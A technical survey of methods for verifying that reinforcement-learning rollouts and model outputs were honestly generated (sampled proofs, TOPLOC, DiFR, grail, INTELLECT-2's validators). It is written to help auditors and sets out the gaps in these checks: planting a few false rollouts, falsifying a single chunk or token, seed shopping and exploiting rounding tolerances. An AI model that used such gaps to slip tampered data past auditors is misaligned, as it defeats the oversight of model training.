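The draw needs its own random value. It can't reuse the value that set the sampling seed, because the trainer knew that value before generating anything. Computing the draw from the commitment alone is also unsafe, because the trainer could retry with new salts, as with the sampling seed. With 1% false rollouts and 459 draws, the trainer would find a subset with no false rollouts after about 100 attempts on average, and each attempt takes only some hashing. A rollout that the trainer fails to prove has to count as false, or the trainer could refuse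 to prove the false ones.

#### Why a few false rollouts can escape

A trainer can influence an update by tampering with fewer than 1% of the rollouts. In a group of 16 where only one rollout succeeds, that rollout gets an advantage of +0.94 and the others get −0.06 each. By planting one solution that the policy would never have written in each of four groups, a trainer can push the weights strongly toward whatever those solutions do. With 459 proofs per step, the auditor has a 62% chance of missing all four. To catch at least one with 99% probability, the auditor would need proofs for about 2,800 of the 4,096 rollouts, which would eliminate most of the savings.

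If the trainer plants one false rollout in every step, the chance of escaping detection falls below 1% after 39 steps, but manipulation of a single step remains hard to catch. The auditor can also check rollouts with large advantages more often, since they change the weights most.

### Proofs of random parts of each rollout

The trainer can prove a small part of every rollout instead of proving some rollouts completely. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong cut the model's computation into chunks, at least two per layer. The 22-layer TinyLlama has 47 chunks and the 80-layer Llama-2-70B has 163. The prover commits to the vectors at every boundary between chunks, and neighboring chunks share the same committed vectors. The verifier, which doesn't need the weights, then picks chunks at random, and the prover shows that each one turns its input vectors into its output vectors correctly. The prover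 must also prove the first and last chunks every time, because they tie the computation to the prompt and the answer.

On TinyLlama, sealing all the boundaries and proving seven chunks (five random ones plus the two ends) took 277 seconds, or 22% of the 1,256 seconds for all 47. The proof shrank from 26 MiB to 1.8 MiB. If b of the M chunks in the middle are false and the verifier draws s of them, it catches the prover with probability

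1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s chunks out of M. With M = 45 and s = 5, the verifier catches eight false chunks with a probability of 64%, but a single false chunk with only 11%.

Whether sampling chunks beats fully proving a random subset of rollouts depends on the kind of cheating. For the same 22% of the work, a trainer could fully prove 22% of the rollouts, and the auditor would catch any given false rollout with 22% probability. Sampling chunks works better against a provider that runs a cheaper model, because that falsifies many chunks. But a dishonest trainer could falsify just one chunk by running the correct model almost to the end and then replacing the last vectors with ones that lead to the tokens it wants. The final chunk would be correct for those vectors, and only the chunk before it would be false.

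Larger models have more chunks, so a sample of the same size covers a smaller share of them. In the test with Llama-2-70B, the prover sealed 163 boundaries and proved three random chunks plus the ends in 21 minutes, and the verifier needed 46 seconds. A single false chunk would have had a 1.9% chance of being caught. Raising that chance to 50% would take 37 independent audits of the same manipulation, and raising it to 95% would take 160. Lim and Yong's prototype does not hide the weights, and it used test parameters that would let whoever generated them forge proofs. The 70B test also had a context limit of eight tokens, and computing the integer model's results took over 13 hours on a CPU.

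#### FlashProve-Next

*FlashProve-Next* raises a different objection to full proofs, that they cover an integer model providers don't run. Its provider generates text with ordinary floating-point software, while added code records intermediate results without changing them. Afterwards the provider commits to the record and proves a random sample of computation blocks and token choices. Each sampled block must match a reference calculation within a rounding tolerance that the provider committed to beforehand. The proof is designed to hide the weights, and the verifier needs only the request, the reply, the proof and the provider's public identifier for the model.

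The guarantee has thresholds. An accepted reply almost certainly has less than a share σ of incorrect computation and less than a share ρ of tokens that break the sampling rule, and both are 0.5 by default. A provider could therefore replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without violating the guarantee. The number of samples per group follows from

k ≥ ln(Q/ε) / −ln(1 − σ),

which is the formula for rollouts with an allowance for Q retries. For 2⁶⁴ retries and a total error of 2⁻⁴⁰, half of it reserved for other parts of the proof, this gives 105 samples each for reading the input, generating the text and choosing the tokens, or 315 in total. Lower thresholds need more samples: 615 at 0.3, 981 at 0.2 and 2,073 at 0.1. The work grows roughly in proportion. By the same formula, a threshold of 1% would take about 7,200 samples per group, nearly as many as there are tokens in an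 8,000-token rollout.

The check also catches many replies below the threshold. If a provider replaced a tenth of the tokens, a draw of 105 token choices would miss them all only about once in 64,000 attempts. But a trainer who wants to steer a rollout may need to change only one token and can then sample the rest from the policy. In a rollout of 8,000 tokens, 105 draws would miss that token with a probability of 98.7%. *FlashProve-Next* deliberately leaves such changes out of scope and defends the default of 0.5 by arguing that realistic cheating corrupts much of the computation. For example, sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block of the computation wrong.

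In tests with five models, all of the about 1.85 million honestly computed matrix blocks fell within the rounding tolerance. In a separate test with Qwen3-0.6B, the verifier rejected all 13 kinds of cheating tried, including 4-bit weights, skipped layers and an altered reply.

The system is still slow. Proving 315 samples for one 152-token reply from Qwen3-0.6B, counting the prompt, took 65 minutes on a consumer GPU, about 1,000 times as long as running the model. A newer version, in which the client or an auditor supplies the random value for the draw, proved 153 samples in 7.5 minutes on a larger GPU, but the argument that it hides the weights is still incomplete. Sable needs 92.5 seconds to prove every one of 4,096 tokens for a model 50 times the size. The sampled proof should scale better with length, though. With a planned improvement, a proof for 32,000 tokens would cover an estimated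 5.2 to 6.6 billion values, compared with 5.25 billion in the 65-minute proof. For now, the main reason to choose *FlashProve-Next* is that it works with ordinary floating-point models.

#### Following a path through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) checks individual neurons instead of proving whole blocks. The server computes the reply and uses a Merkle tree to commit to the activation (output value) of every neuron. The verifier picks a random output neuron, asks for its value and the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and recomputes its value from theirs using the committed weights. It then picks one of those earlier neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the model's input.

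Checking neurons at random positions doesn't work well, though it would be simpler than checking a path. When Anchuri and colleagues compared different models, the discrepancies typically appeared only in late layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually miss them. A path must go through the late layers, and it ends at the input, which the server cannot change.

The server's extra work falls from minutes to milliseconds because it computes hashes instead of a proof. In exchange, the guarantee covers only the detection of a server that used a model with substantially different behavior. In tests on the image classifier ResNet-18 and on Llama-2-7B, the check never missed a model that behaved very differently. Three attempts to forge activations also failed, including one that used gradient descent to search for values that would pass. The claim that forging is hard in general is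 a conjecture. The method also reveals activations and weights along the path, so it does not suit closed models.

When applied to rollouts, this check has the same gap that participants found in Templar Research's network. If a trainer runs the correct model over text that another model generated, every path passes. To catch this, the verifier would also have to look at the logits for some tokens and repeat the random choice of those tokens.

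### Rerunning the model

A verifier who has the weights can run a teacher-forced pass over the finished rollout and compare the results. *DiFR* puts this at 3 to 5 times faster than generating the text, while Jaghouar and colleagues put it at up to 100 times faster for INTELLECT-2. The figures presumably differ because the speedup depends on how many texts a machine generates at once.

If the trainer generated the rollouts with an exact integer model, the verifier can rerun the model and require identical tokens, which establishes the same thing as a full proof. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as much GPU time as running its integer model, so rerunning all 4,096 rollouts of the example step should take about five GPU-hours and cost $12. Floating-point models can also give repeatable results if both sides use the same hardware and specially written software that fixes the order of additions,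 but most systems don't do this. *DiFR* cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times through one large model without random sampling, produced 80 different texts. When results aren't repeatable, the verifier needs a comparison that tolerates rounding errors but still detects cheating.

#### TOPLOC's fingerprints

TOPLOC, by Ong and colleagues, compares the model's last hidden state, the vector from which it computes the logits. Rounding errors mostly affect small entries, so the method records only the 128 largest entries, once every 32 tokens. It stores them as a polynomial that returns each entry's value at its position. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for the full vectors of 32 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B.

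The verifier recomputes the vector and compares the 128 entries. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The verifier rejects the rollout if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

Ong and colleagues tested this with chat prompts on three models of 8 to 10 billion weights, and in some experiments also on a 70-billion-weight model. In honest runs with different GPU types, numbers of GPUs and attention software, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed. When another model had generated the text, at least 125 did. Secretly adding an instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos in every answer, changed at least 67. The check therefore produced no false positives or false negatives. However, they chose the thresholds after looking at the errors in these same experiments, so the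 perfect score is weaker evidence than one from an independent test would be.

The TOPLOC paper reports only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model, and predicts that slight fine-tuning updates will be much harder to detect than a change of model. Consecutive policies in reinforcement learning differ by such an update, which left about 99% of the 16-bit weights unchanged in experiments by Miahi and Belilovsky. A TOPLOC fingerprint can therefore show that a machine ran roughly the right model, but probably not that it used the weights from step 700 rather than step 699.

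TOPLOC also cannot detect text written by a smaller model if the right model produced the fingerprints. *DiFR* extends this objection to fingerprints of internal states in general, because they show that the model could have processed the text but not that it generated it.

#### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

*DiFR*'s main method, Token-DiFR, addresses this objection by checking the tokens themselves. The verifier computes the logits, adds the same random noise as the generating machine (which it can derive from the seed), and finds the token with the highest total. If the recorded token is a different one, its score is the gap between the two tokens' totals. In the earlier Gumbel-max example, "equal" won with 3.89 and "42" had 2.81, so recording "42" would give a gap of 1.08. Rounding usually causes small gaps. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages over many tokens and raises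 an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The generating machine only has to use the agreed seed.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 chat prompts and up to 512 generated tokens per prompt. The honest runs came from different GPUs and setups. The other runs each had one deliberate fault, such as compressed weights or a different seed. The thresholds were set on half of the data and tested on the other half.

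The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The scores measure how well the method separates faulty from honest runs while keeping false alarms below 1%. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens checked | Different seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
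| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The first column is the most useful for training. If a trainer generates many rollouts under different seeds and selects which ones to keep, a verifier can detect this from a few hundred tokens of any one it kept. The method missed the small temperature change on this model even with 10,000 tokens, but detected it within a few thousand tokens when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

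A simpler check measures only the probability the model assigns to the recorded tokens, without using the seed. A provider with compressed weights could pass it by adjusting the temperature until the average looked right. This trick did not work against Token-DiFR.

Changing a few tokens would probably go undetected, though. In honest runs of Qwen3-8B, the verifier's top-k and top-p filters would have removed about one in 2,000 recorded tokens. An honest rollout of 8,000 tokens would contain about four such tokens, and a single deliberate replacement would look no different.

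*DiFR* also describes an improved fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which compresses hidden states with a random projection. It detected 4-bit weights from two to four tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it does not check how the tokens were chosen, so *DiFR* recommends combining it with Token-DiFR when the stakes are high.

#### grail

Templar Research's network uses another fingerprint, grail, which Miahi and Belilovsky describe. For every token, the generating machine takes the 32 largest entries of a hidden state, rounds them on a logarithmic scale and condenses them into a 4-byte sketch. Validators recompute the sketches and allow for differences caused by hardware. An 8,000-token rollout needs 32 KB of sketches, about half as much as with TOPLOC.

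Miahi and Belilovsky put the security of the sketches at about 148 bits, but give no detection or false-alarm rates. This figure presumably measures how hard it is to guess valid sketches without running the model. It doesn't cover where the text came from, which is the weakness that early participants exploited. In training runs, accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points on both math and programming problems.

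### How INTELLECT-2 checked its rollouts

INTELLECT-2 used checks of this kind during a real training run. Over two weeks in 2025, Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rollouts from volunteers' machines, while its own trusted machines validated the rollouts and updated the weights. Every round used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 prompts.

After downloading a new version of the policy, each machine hashed the file and compared the result with the published hash. This check catches accidental damage to the file, but a dishonest volunteer could still run a different model. To guard against that, the machines attached TOPLOC fingerprints to every rollout. Computing the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%.

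The validators checked sampling by looking at the probabilities that the policy gave to the recorded tokens. In honestly sampled text, most of these are close to 1. If a smaller model wrote the text, a second cluster appears near 0, because the smaller model repeatedly produces tokens to which the policy gives low probability. The test catches a crude model substitution, but it doesn't catch a volunteer who generates several honest answers and submits only the best.

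**Stopping.** The validators applied the rule described earlier, with its 10% threshold for the stop token.

The validators also recomputed which prompts each machine should have worked on. The volunteers' machines ran the unit tests for programming problems, and the validators checked only that the reported rewards were within a permitted range.

The validators checked random subsets of the submissions, which usually took less than a minute. After the machines received new weights, it took about 22 minutes to collect enough verified rollouts for a batch, or 29 minutes in the run with longer answers, so validation added very little time. If a file failed a check, the network rejected it, penalized the machine's owner and removed the machine.

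The run accepted rollouts from weights at least two rounds old, rather than requiring current ones, because sending out a new version took so long. In a preliminary test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four steps did not hurt training.

### Cheating to save money and cheating to steer

The case for statistical checks assumes that cheaters usually want to save compute. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that volunteers who don't know which rollouts the validators will check have a reason to generate all of them honestly. *DiFR* adds that a wrong model or setting affects every output, so checking a small sample is enough to detect it. Both arguments hold for these cheaters because they have to cheat often to save a worthwhile amount of compute.

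Lim and Yong work out how large the penalty has to be. If a cheater gains g each time, the verifier audits a share a of the work and an audit detects the cheating with probability p, then the penalty F has to satisfy

a · p · F > g.

If a check has a 1.9% chance of detecting a single false chunk in Llama-2-70B, the penalty must be 54 times the gain when the verifier audits every rollout, and 537 times when it audits a tenth. A more reliable check allows a smaller penalty. If Token-DiFR catches a wrong seed nearly every time, a penalty a little over ten times the gain is enough when the verifier audits a tenth of the rollouts.

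By contrast, a developer who wants to influence what its model learns pays the full cost of generation anyway, needs to change only a few rollouts or tokens, and may value the result more than any fine. Tolerances also help such a developer. Lim and Yong cite a construction by Or Zamir in which small deviations, each acceptable within its own layer, combine to steer a network's final output. Neither a 0.5 threshold nor an average over thousands of tokens rules out this kind of cheating.

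Critics also object that recomputation requires too much access. *FlashProve-Next* points out that TOPLOC and DiFR work when the verifier has the weights, the full text and the seed, which customers of a closed model never have. *DiFR* acknowledges that needing the weights is a limitation. This requirement matters little to a training network that hands out its weights, but it rules out these checks for most inspectors of a closed model. A developer could let an inspector rerun rollouts on a computer on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave, but the inspector would then have to trust that computer.

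### Which check suits which verifier

A verifier should first determine whether it can get the weights, and then whether it needs to catch isolated changes or only systematic ones. The costs in the table are for the example step of 4,096 rollouts with 8,000 tokens each.

| Verifier | Suitable check | Cost per step | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with its own weights and volunteers on mixed hardware | Token-DiFR with assigned seeds, plus fingerprints, on a random subset | One forward pass per checked rollout | A few changed tokens; slightly older weights |
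| Network or auditor with the weights, if the trainer generates with an exact integer model | Rerunning every rollout | About $12 | No false rollout |
| Auditor without the weights who is looking for systematic substitution | Full proofs for 459 random rollouts | About $62 | A handful of false rollouts |
| Inspector without the weights who suspects a few planted rollouts | Full proofs for all rollouts | About $550 | No false rollout |
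| Auditor of a closed model that has to run on ordinary floating-point software | *FlashProve-Next* | Not measured at this size | Small changes to the text |

The dollar figures for full proofs come from Sable, whose proofs gradually reveal the model's weights. With 459 proofs per step, the trainer would reach the critical number of about 19,000 proofs after 41 steps. If it proved everything, it would reach that number in fewer than five steps. A closed model would need a version of Sable that hides the weights, or proofs that only a trusted auditor receives.
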